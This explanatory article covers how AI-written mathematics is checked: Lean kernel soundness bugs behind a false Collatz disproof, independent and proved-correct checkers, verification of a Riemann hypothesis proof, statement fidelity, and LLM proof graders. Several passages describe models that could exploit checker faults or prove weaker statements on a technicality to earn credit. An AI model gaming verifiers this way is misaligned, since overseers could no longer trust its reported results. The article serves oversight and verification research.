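On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with help from AI. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians have long believed this, but nobody had proved it. Kumar's disproof had no gaps and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it relied on a missing check in how the kernel handles certain definitions of data types.

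Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, described what happened next in a postmortem quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) confirm that the bug could get a false proof past comparator.

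Kumar's disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, because of a bug unrelated to the one in Lean's kernel. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and the developers had fixed it a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean's kernel, suggested instead that models had become good enough to find such bugs.

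OpenAI's researchers soon found more with their internal models. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (2026), from 21 August, list several further faults that could have led the kernel to accept something false:

| Kind of fault | Did nanoda share it? |
|---|---|
| The kernel reused the results of earlier comparisons in a way that could make a later one wrong | No, it rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent had built |
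| The kernel skipped a check on some malformed expressions | Yes, it accepted the same false proof |
| Memory corruption on computers with a lot of memory | No |
| Bugs in outside software that the kernel used for arithmetic with large numbers | Not if a kernel does its arithmetic with other software |

As a precaution, the developers also made the kernel verify some of the rules it generates instead of assuming they are right.

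These faults give little reason to doubt ordinary mathematics in Lean. De Moura noted that the Collatz bug was an error in the program, not in Lean's logic, and that nobody writing proofs in the normal way could trigger it, because an earlier part of Lean catches the malformed input. The July and August faults would mostly matter to someone looking for them, or to a model that has many attempts and gets credit whenever the checker accepts. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the false disproof, acknowledges soundness bugs in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, an older system.

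An overseer would not learn much about a kernel from a false acceptance rate like those for reference checkers. A reference checker makes mistakes on ordinary references, so its rate on a test set gives some indication of its future performance. A kernel may be right about every proof written in good faith and still accept a false one that exploits a fault nobody has noticed. The overseer needs to know how hard such a fault is to find and how long the kernel would accept the false proof before somebody noticed.

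*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* announces a bet that, within a year of the post, someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator but is flawed. Under the bet's terms, the flaw must take at least 48 hours to find even though two or more experienced Lean programmers are discussing the proof. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

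### What a second kernel adds

A proof of a false theorem can pass two kernels only by exploiting a fault in each, which is much harder than exploiting a fault in one. De Moura concluded from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as users keep both kernels up to date.

As with a second check on references, the benefit depends on the two programs making different mistakes. Kernels can share a fault if one copies code from another. The checker lean4lean had the Collatz bug too, because it handles the relevant definitions with code translated from the official kernel. Kernels can also share a fault without any copying, as the August proof that both Lean and nanoda wrongly accepted may show. And a model that can read the bug reports for both kernels can look for a combination of bugs that gets an invalid proof past both. It is therefore wrong to multiply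 the two kernels' small probabilities of failure as if their faults were independent.

Lean's developers run a public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, where anyone can compare kernels. It gives each kernel some proofs that it must accept and others, many based on known faults, that it must reject. Lean's page *Checker "kiota"* shows the results for a kernel written from scratch:

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
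|---|---|---|---|
| 150 inputs it must accept | 147 | 0 | 3 |
| 97 inputs it must reject | 95 | 0 | 2 |

Kiota checked the whole of Mathlib in 36.8 minutes. A result like this shows that a kernel is free of known faults, but it doesn't show how many unknown faults remain.

Formal proofs have an advantage over most other evidence because anyone can keep the exported file and check it again. When developers fix a fault in a kernel, an overseer can run old proofs through the corrected version, and any proof that depended on the fault will fail. Rechecking doesn't help with decisions already based on a false proof, so someone with a lot at stake may want to use several kernels from the start.

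### Checkers that people have proved correct

Another way to reduce the risk is to prove mathematically that the checker works. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete checker for the current version of Lean apart from the official one. Carneiro wrote it in Lean itself, which makes it possible to state and prove theorems about it. It could check all of Mathlib and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel.

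Such a proof of correctness starts from a precise mathematical definition of Lean's rules, separate from any program that applies them. It then has to establish two things:

- If the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement really does follow from the rules.
- The rules never lead to a contradiction.

The first theorem rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the false Collatz disproof. The second is about Lean's logic. Without it, a checker could apply every rule correctly and still accept a false statement because the rules were inconsistent.

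Carneiro had proved only parts of his checker, lean4lean, correct. A partial proof does not rule out bugs in the rest of the program, and lean4lean later turned out to have the Collatz bug in code taken from the official kernel.

Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, both have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to a November 2026 statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities reported in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

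This is a stronger guarantee than any amount of testing, but it holds only if the definition of the rules is right, some other checker verifies the proof of correctness, and the compiler and hardware run the program as written. Even then, a proof that the whole of Lean's logic is free of contradictions has to assume something that this logic can't prove, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Mathematicians are generally comfortable with such assumptions.

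### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of these methods so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, all of these points lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, and mathematicians can deduce a great deal about how prime numbers are distributed.

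Alpöge released a four-page note and a Lean library instead of a conventional paper. The library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading it at one line a second for 40 hours a week would take more than two years. Alpöge acknowledged that some of the methods were outside his field and that he didn't yet fully understand them. Nobody could check the proof by following the argument, and its authors' reputation wasn't enough to settle such a famous problem.

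On his blog a week before, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions that people should ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

The first was easier than usual because Alpöge hadn't written the statement himself. Mathlib already contained one, from a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described more than a year earlier. For the second, TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people independently built the library without errors and all got the same proof file.

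Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the other checks and kept a public log of them. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes one of the most thorough, in which a computer with no network connection rebuilt the library from the beginning. The resulting file, more than 61.5 billion bytes long, was identical to the original. This was the position on 22 November, two days after Alpöge published the proof:

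| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Building all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Lean's official kernel, one file at a time | Accepted every file |
| lean4lean, one file at a time | Accepted every file, five of them after a rerun with a higher limit |
| nanoda, on the complete exported proof | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche, on the complete exported proof | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
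| Match between the five theorems and their trusted statements | Confirmed by two independent tools |
| Lean's official kernel, on the complete exported proof | Still running |
| A single run of the whole process from start to finish | Still running |

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that the finished checks had found no errors, so the two still running were extra precautions. Nanoda used 80 processor threads, so its total computing time was no more than about 37 hours. Even a modest research group could run a check of that size.

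On 21 November, without waiting for the last two checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint announcement, endorsed by Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, certifying that both the statement and the proof were correct. They had used the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and tools that outside developers had written in other programming languages. They ran these checks on the exported proof so that any hostile code in the original files couldn't interfere.

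The variety of checkers matters more than their number. A fault like the one behind the false Collatz disproof would have had to exist in several separately written programs, including two with proofs that rule out such faults. Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of an error was about zero.

The certificate covers only what the five theorems state. They include the Riemann hypothesis and its extension to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The proof doesn't settle similar conjectures about much wider families of functions.

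The checks also left the argument unexplained. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already published a draft to help colleagues follow the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Passing a kernel's check doesn't shorten that process.

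## Checking that the formal statement says what was asked

Mathlib already contained a reviewed statement of the Riemann hypothesis when Alpöge published his proof. For most results, someone has to write the formal statement first, and increasingly a model does this. A formal statement has fidelity if it means the same as the informal claim it represents. A valid proof of a statement that lacks fidelity may not establish the informal claim.

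A kernel can't detect that a formal statement differs from what the user asked, because it receives only the formal statement and the proof. The user's intended claim is written in English or not written down at all. Comparator has the same limit, since it takes the trusted statement as given.

### Two honest mistakes

Subtracting 1 from a number and adding 1 again should give the same number, so a user might ask a model to prove this:

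```lean
theorem back_again (n : ℕ) : n - 1 + 1 = n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) start at 0. They include no negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero and 0 − 1 is 0. When n is 0, the left side is 0 + 1, or 1, and the statement is false. The user can repair it by assuming that n is greater than 0, or by using the integers, where 0 − 1 is −1.

Another easy mistake is to forget that a set can be empty. Take the claim that some finite set of whole numbers has no largest member. It is false, because any finite set with at least one number in it has a largest. But Lean accepts this proof:

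```lean
theorem no_largest : ∃ S : Finset ℕ,
    ∀ n ∈ S, ∃ m ∈ S, n < m :=
  ⟨∅, by simp⟩
```

The statement is that there is a finite set S such that, for every n in S, there is a larger number m in S. The proof takes S to be the empty set, which has no members, so any claim about all of its members is true. If the user had also required S to be nonempty, the statement would have been false and therefore impossible to prove.

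The subtraction mistake makes a true claim unprovable, so the user will probably notice when no proof arrives. The empty-set mistake is more dangerous because it makes a false claim provable, and the proof passes every check in the previous section. Subtraction can do this too, because Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers. A model could therefore prove that n − 5 = 0 has a solution other than 5.

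Contradictory assumptions also make a theorem worthless. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give the example of a theorem called `primes_are_odd`, which assumes that a number is both prime and equal to 4. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about it.

### Where the mistakes come from

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 formal statements, including 1,642 open problems, that Google DeepMind runs with outside contributors. They sorted 291 mistakes that they had fixed:

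| Kind of mistake | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the source | 140 | The source asks whether a graph of some kind exists, but the statement covers only graphs on one fixed set of points |
| Misunderstanding how Lean defines something | 103 | A definition requires all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd, including the zeros above its highest power |
| Missing a convention the source takes for granted | 23 | The source means "for all large enough N", but the statement covers every N |
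| An error in the source | 16 | A later paper leaves out "at most" from the original question |
| Misreading Lean's syntax | 9 | Misplaced parentheses |

Even the best journals print theorems that are false if taken literally. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) gives formal statements of the main results of 50 recent papers. In seven of the papers, a theorem lacked an assumption it needed, though most of these omissions were trivial. One inequality, for instance, fails in the smallest case because the logarithm of 1 is 0. A formal statement has to include such assumptions, which human readers fill in without noticing.

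### How to review a statement

A reviewer can go through these steps:

1. **Read the statement and every definition it depends on.** Names prove nothing. As the Lean community checklist warns, anyone can write a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`.
2. **Prefer definitions from Mathlib.** Its maintainers have reviewed them, and many people have used them in other proofs. For a theorem that Mathlib doesn't state, the checklist requires a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.
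3. **Test small and extreme cases.** Try 0, 1, the empty set and whatever else the source might have ignored.
4. **Derive known consequences.** If someone has written a new definition of "prime", it should be possible to prove that 2 is prime and 1 is not. Over a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are tests or basic facts of this kind.
5. **Translate the statement back into English and compare.** The translator shouldn't see the original claim or any comments in the Lean file, because either could suggest what the statement was supposed to mean.

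*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the extreme cases matter. The informal claim was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. A model's translation looked right, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. One of three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10.

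### What a program can do

Programs are good at the third step. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, wrote checkers that look for concrete counterexamples, contradictory assumptions, and risky operations such as subtraction of natural numbers or division by something that could be zero. They ran the checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, which contained about 10,000 statements, including many duplicates. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings and proved that 398 of them were real defects. Half of these defects were axioms in a single benchmark.

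*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a test for contradictory assumptions in a theorem. A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof doesn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

This test caught a mistake that every language model they tried had missed. The source listed the zeros of a certain function by absolute value, but the formal statement assumed they were listed by real part. No such list exists, because the function has zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can come first. The translation back into English had seemed faithful, and Lean had accepted the proof. The test's drawback is that it needs a finished proof.

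Language models can do the back-translation and the comparison, and they can also audit a whole file and find mistakes that experts miss. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing their 50 statements by hand and reviewed each one in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol check for subtle errors, test special cases and look for easy proofs or disproofs. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. Nobody has found another mistake since the release, although outside teams had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the statements by October 2026.

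Trying to prove both a formal statement and its negation is a useful way to test the statement. *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs the prover AlphaProof on its collection, and most of the proofs and disproofs it finds expose a faulty statement. An easy proof of a famous open problem is therefore a reason to reread the formal statement.

A person still has to decide what the source means. "Fourier transform" and "solution of a differential equation" each have several definitions, and papers don't always make clear which one they use. Browning and colleagues sometimes had to ask the authors.

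### When an AI system solves an easier problem

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand mathematical problems, many of them in brief remarks, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, to find a Lean proof for problem 124. In the discussion that followed (Nguyễn, 2025, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*), Kevin Buzzard pointed out that the proof was very short and asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy".

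Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had proved the easier version, which appeared in two obscure 1997 collections, and its proof did not seem to apply to the harder version in the original paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, so the problem followed from a known result.

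Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalization. But Bloom considered the statement a correct version of something Erdős had asked, so the fault was in the source. Finding it required knowing the history of the problem, because comparing the Lean code with the 1997 text wouldn't have exposed it.

Problem 728 was vague on the website. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the first AI proof settled one reading of it, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that reading. Participants in the website's forum worked out the intended version. On 5 January 2026 the proof's finder, Barreto, asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to that version, and Aristotle produced a formal proof the next day. In other cases the error was in the formal statement. The statement for problem 480 required *m* to be nonzero when it should have required *n* to be nonzero,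 and an AI system's attempt to prove it revealed the mistake.

Authors can prevent some of this confusion by stating exactly what they have proved. For example, Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a formal disproof of one of Erdős's conjectures about distances between points, with a warning in the description that the theorem is weaker than the one a public benchmark requires.

### Tao's list

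In February 2026, a group of mathematicians was about to reveal its solutions to ten research problems it had set as a public challenge. Tao expected many AI-generated proofs, some trustworthy and some dubious. He wrote that a Lean proof can give extremely high confidence, but listed ways in which one can be unsatisfactory or even worthless if an AI system wrote it without supervision from a Lean expert:

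1. The proof adds axioms beyond the standard three, or relies on malicious code that interferes with Lean.
2. The formal statement contains a subtle error that lets the model prove the claim "on a technicality". Tao considers this a particular risk if an AI system also wrote the statement.

Comparator and the axiom check deal with most of the first item. For the second, the best protection is to have someone other than the prover write and review the statement, preferably before a proof exists. People have already used *Formal Conjectures* in this way. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, a formal proof of a statement already in the collection confirmed the counterexample. OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, also used the collection's statement, apart from changes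 to things like notation.

This works for famous problems, but in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), Timothy Chow pointed out that an ordinary lemma in a new paper is much harder to deal with. Nobody will have prepared a statement in advance, and the average referee can't easily tell whether the theorem in Lean is the same as the one in the paper, even if the author is honest and helpful.

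### How often models translate faithfully

*ReForm* (2025) presents a system that translates mathematical claims into Lean and reports an expert check of its output. The experts judged 86.1% of the system's statements correct on miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, and 69.4% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises.

Zhang and colleagues tested newer systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as accepted if it compiled, meaning that Lean could make sense of it, and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for fidelity. For the last two systems in this table, GPT-5.2 was the only judge:

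| System | Compiled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 24% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 with search and Lean's error messages | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96% | 83% |

Error messages from Lean helped GPT-5.2 write many more statements that compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the fidelity test. A model that keeps editing a statement until Lean accepts it can change what the statement means. Among runs with error messages, the judges accepted as faithful 83% of the statements that took one or two steps and only 12% of those that took 19 or more.

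The two newest models probably did better than 83%. When Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed their 54 rejected translations, they attributed only four of the rejections to translation errors. But nobody reviewed the accepted ones, Opus was partly judging its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

Human translators make plenty of mistakes too, as audits of existing collections show:

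| Collection | Share of statements with errors |
|---|---|
| miniF2F | 16% (*ReForm*) or about 40% (*miniF2F-Lean Revisited*) |
| ProofNet | 39% (*ReForm*) or 56% (labels used by Mei and Douglas) |
| 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* | At least 14% |
| 50 *Annals* theorems, after expert review | 22% |

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) also found that most of the formal problems in that benchmark were easier than the originals. Estimates for the benchmark probably differ so much because auditors used different versions and didn't agree on what counts as an error. Many errors are harmless or make a problem impossible. Of the 14 faulty statements from *Formal Conjectures*, only three were weaker than intended, the kind of error that would let a model get credit for something it hadn't proved.

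### How well automatic tests agree with experts

In *ReForm*, a language model judged 87.7% of the miniF2F translations and 65.6% of the ProofNet translations to be faithful, close to the experts' figures. But the percentages could be close even if the model often misjudged individual statements, as long as it wrongly accepted about as many as it wrongly rejected.

Zhang and colleagues compared their test's verdict on each of 59 translations by Aristotle with the majority verdict of three human reviewers. The two matched 91.5% of the time, while pairs of reviewers agreed with each other between 76% and 91% of the time. Most of the translations were good, so the 91.5% figure is weak evidence of how well the test catches bad ones. Only six translations compiled but were unfaithful according to the majority. The test accepted two of these, and the reviewers had disagreed about one of the two.

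Mei and Douglas had more faulty statements to work with. Their own method combines language models with numerical tests and the test for contradictory assumptions. One of their sets contains formulas about special functions, such as the gamma function, and another is ProofNet. These are the false acceptance and false rejection rates that follow from their counts:

| Method | Special functions: false acceptance / false rejection | ProofNet: false acceptance / false rejection |
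|---|---|---|
| Combined method | 2% / 45% | 7% / 15% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 10% / 18% | 13% / 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 25% / 12% | 22% / 1% |

The ProofNet figures are the fairer test because Mei and Douglas developed their method on special functions. Some of the rejections counted as false were correct. In a third set, experts found real defects in 61 of the statements labeled correct.

The mechanical tests add the most where they apply. In that third set, the numerical test flagged 41 statements labelled correct, and all 41 were defective, mostly because the informal claim was wrong. But many statements can't be tested numerically, and sampling points won't reveal that a formula holds for more numbers than the formal statement covers.

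As with references, a flag is less likely to be correct when faults are rarer. This may be why so few of the rejections of GPT-6 Astra's and Opus 5.5's translations were justified.

### Why software is harder

A proof that a program is correct shows only that it meets its specification, the formal description of what it should do. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that software engineers have long held that errors in specifications can be as dangerous as errors in code. The team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise the formal specifications many times to match what the team wanted the system to do.

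Even simple tasks are easy to specify badly. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If the items are customer records sorted by name, it may also need a rule for ordering two customers with the same name.

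The specification for a payroll system has to cover tax bands, part-time staff, sick pay and corrections to last month's figures. It can end up as long as the program, and checking it can take as much work as reading the code. The overseer then loses the advantage that a short statement gives in a case like Fermat's Last Theorem.

The review steps also work less well for software. Mathematicians can compare a new definition with textbooks and known theorems, but there may be nothing similar to compare a new program with. Its users may not know what they want it to do in an unusual case until that case happens. The specification also has to describe the hardware and other programs that the software depends on, and any of those descriptions could be wrong.

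An overseer can avoid some of this work by asking for a proof of something narrower. Necula's safety policies were manageable because they covered little more than which memory a program could use. The overseer can also use a short, slow program as the specification and have the model prove that its faster version always gives the same output. The overseer then has to read only the short program, but something like a payroll system may not have a short version.

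## Using a model to grade an informal proof

Many of the proofs that AI models write are in ordinary mathematical language, with no formal version for a kernel to check. Experts read such proofs slowly, so researchers increasingly use another language model to grade them. The grader receives a problem and a proof, and either passes or fails the proof or gives it a score. Many studies of these graders score proofs from 0 to 7, as mathematical olympiads do.

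A solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) contains the kind of mistake a grader has to find. The solution first shows that a certain set can't contain both a number and its negative. Later it uses this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. A reader who remembers the earlier result only roughly could easily miss the mistake.

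Unlike a kernel, a grader can overlook such a step, or give different verdicts when it reads the same proof twice.

### Ways to set up a grader

The simplest design is a single grader that reads the proof once. It often also gets a reference solution, which is a correct proof to compare with, and a marking scheme that lists the points for each part. Other designs try to make the grader stricter or its verdict easier to check:

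- Several graders read the proof independently, and the harshest verdict counts. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, had GPT-5.6 Luna review each proof eight times against a reference solution. They failed the proof if any of the reviews found a substantive error.
- The grader has to find the first error. It reads from the beginning, stops at the first step that is wrong or doesn't follow, and quotes it. A person can then check one passage instead of the whole proof.
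- A second model checks the grader's objections, to see whether the errors it reports are really there.
- A model rewrites the proof as small self-contained steps, and a grader judges them one at a time.

### Measuring a grader's mistakes

To count a grader's false acceptances and false rejections, researchers need to know which proofs are correct. If experts scored the proofs from 0 to 7, researchers have to choose the lowest score that counts as correct, usually 6 or 7. An accepted wrong proof is called a false positive in some papers and a false negative in others, depending on whether the grader's job is to find correct proofs or wrong ones.

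Scores contain more information than a pass or fail, and researchers often compare them using quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Like Cohen's kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, but it also takes account of how far apart the scores are:

QWK = 1 − (Σ *w<sub>ij</sub>* *O<sub>ij</sub>*) ÷ (Σ *w<sub>ij</sub>* *E<sub>ij</sub>*), where *w<sub>ij</sub>* = (*i* − *j*)<sup>2</sup> ÷ (*N* − 1)<sup>2</sup>

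*O<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of proofs that the expert scored *i* and the grader scored *j*. *E<sub>ij</sub>* is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated, and *N* is the number of possible scores, which is 8 on the olympiad scale. The weight *w* is proportional to the square of the gap between the two scores, so an error of six points counts 36 times as much as an error of one point.

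Suppose an expert and two graders score four proofs:

| | Proof A | Proof B | Proof C | Proof D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Grader 1 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Grader 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Grader 1 differs from the expert by 0, 1, 2 and 1 points, so the average squared gap is (0 + 1 + 4 + 1) ÷ 4, or 1.5. Comparing each of the expert's scores with each of Grader 1's gives 16 pairs with an average squared gap of 17. QWK is therefore 1 − 1.5 ÷ 17, or about 0.91. The (*N* − 1)<sup>2</sup> factor cancels out. Grader 2 differs from Grader 1 only in giving full marks to proof C, which the expert considered nearly worthless. Grader 2's two averages are 9.5 and 20, so its QWK is only about 0.53.

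QWK counts scores that are too low as heavily as scores that are too high, but an overseer usually worries more about scores that are too high. Researchers therefore also report bias, the average number of points by which the grader's scores exceed the expert's.

Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any grader can match their grades. *GTBench* (2026) compares gradings of graduate-level graph theory proofs. Two pairs of experts agreed with kappas between 0.48 and 0.77, while a model grader agreed with two of the experts with kappas between 0.48 and 0.64.

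### Olympiad solutions with planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested graders on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They started from correct solutions and planted errors that should lower the score by a particular number of points, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, so the flawed solutions looked a lot like good ones. Two experts graded the solutions independently. Their scores had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.76 and were within a point of each other 85% of the time.

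The researchers tested 14 models on this set. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, none reached a QWK of 0.70, which is sometimes treated as the minimum for automated scoring in education. Without either, the best model reached 0.53.

The table shows how well four of the models graded with the reference and marking scheme, using two methods. The first takes the most common of 16 scores. The second, MABGrader, has the model argue for every possible score and then judge how fair each one is, concentrating on the scores that look most promising.

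| Model | Most common of 16: QWK / bias | MABGrader: QWK / bias |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 / −0.62 | 0.66 / −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 / +1.38 | 0.63 / +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 / +1.81 | 0.57 / −0.98 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 / +2.15 | 0.35 / +0.20 |

With the first method, three of the four models scored proofs more than a point too high on average. Taking 16 scores instead of one raised QWK by only about 5% across the models tested, because a grader that misses an error once will often miss it again. MABGrader greatly reduced the overscoring, but it needs a reference solution.

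Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 write faulty solutions designed to look right. These were slightly easier to grade than solutions with errors planted by people, with QWK 0.07 higher on average. Training on such solutions raised a small model's QWK on similar material. With a reference, the QWK of the model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 0.36 to 0.47. Without one, it rose from −0.11 to 0.06, still close to chance.

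With just 48 solutions to six problems, small differences between models mean little. The gap between the models and the experts is more convincing because it appeared for every model.

### How many wrong proofs get through

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had hoped to use GPT-5 to grade proofs automatically. They gave it 48 attempted proofs of the two hardest problems they were studying from the 2025 USAMO. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven, a false acceptance rate of about 15%. A much weaker model, GPT-OSS, had written the proofs, so a more capable writer can't explain GPT-5's mistakes. Neither giving GPT-5 a correct solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts solved the problem.

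The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Mahdavi and colleagues tested several prompts on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, using another set of proofs, few of which were correct. With a general prompt, the model accepted almost every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A strict prompt raised that share to 58%, but the model then rejected 13% of the correct proofs.

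False acceptance rates were higher for university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of 272 problems. Seven models then graded the same proofs using marking schemes that the experts had refined. The strongest grader, GPT-5.2 Pro, accepted 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and the most lenient, Llama 4 Maverick, accepted 74.8%. The experts had passed 67.7% of all the proofs, so about one in six of the proofs GPT-5.2 Pro accepted were wrong.

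The 38% isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 15%, because many of the failed proofs in *QEDBENCH* have a sound structure and one subtle but fatal gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. These are harder to catch than proofs with several serious mistakes. All of these graders are several versions old, and newer models may well do better.

### Missing steps, confident style and unusual routes

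Graders often accept a proof that leaves out something important. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) needed to filter out wrong solutions before comparing the style of the correct ones, so they used problems with a known final answer. GPT-OSS-120B first checked the answer and then whether the solution justified every step.

To test this filter, the researchers had GPT-5.4 grade 200 of the solutions too. The two disagreed on 17, and the researchers settled those by hand. The filter was right about four and wrong about 13:

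| What the filter did | Number of solutions |
|---|---|
| Accepted a solution with an important step missing | 10 |
| Rejected a valid argument that reused an earlier pattern of reasoning | 2 |
| Rejected a solution because the problem's wording was confusing | 1 |

Most of the ten incomplete solutions used a method that could plausibly have worked if someone had filled in the gap. The filter's estimated accuracy of 93.5% is probably too high, because nobody checked the 183 solutions on which the two graders agreed. If both graders overlooked a missing step, their verdict was still counted as correct.

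Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, looked at how graders come to accept flawed proofs. Sometimes the grader repeats the flawed reasoning and agrees with it. In other cases it works out the missing justification itself and passes the proof as if the author had supplied it. This second mistake is natural for a strong grader, which can fill in gaps easily.

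One remedy is a prompt that tells the grader to repair the proof, and to fail it if the repair requires any substantial change. Another tells the grader to find and quote the first error. No single prompt was enough. With the strictest one, the grader correctly identified only 108 of 140 errors, while with 12 prompts together, it caught nearly all of them. But prompts designed to find errors also made the grader report errors that didn't exist, and some led it to reject more than a third of the correct proofs.

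Naik and colleagues therefore built a less strict combination of 12 readings under eight different prompts, which accepts a proof if at least eight of the readings accept it. It raised the accuracy of small models by up to 9.1 percentage points and made their verdicts more consistent. On one benchmark, the share of proofs on which Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict three times in a row rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

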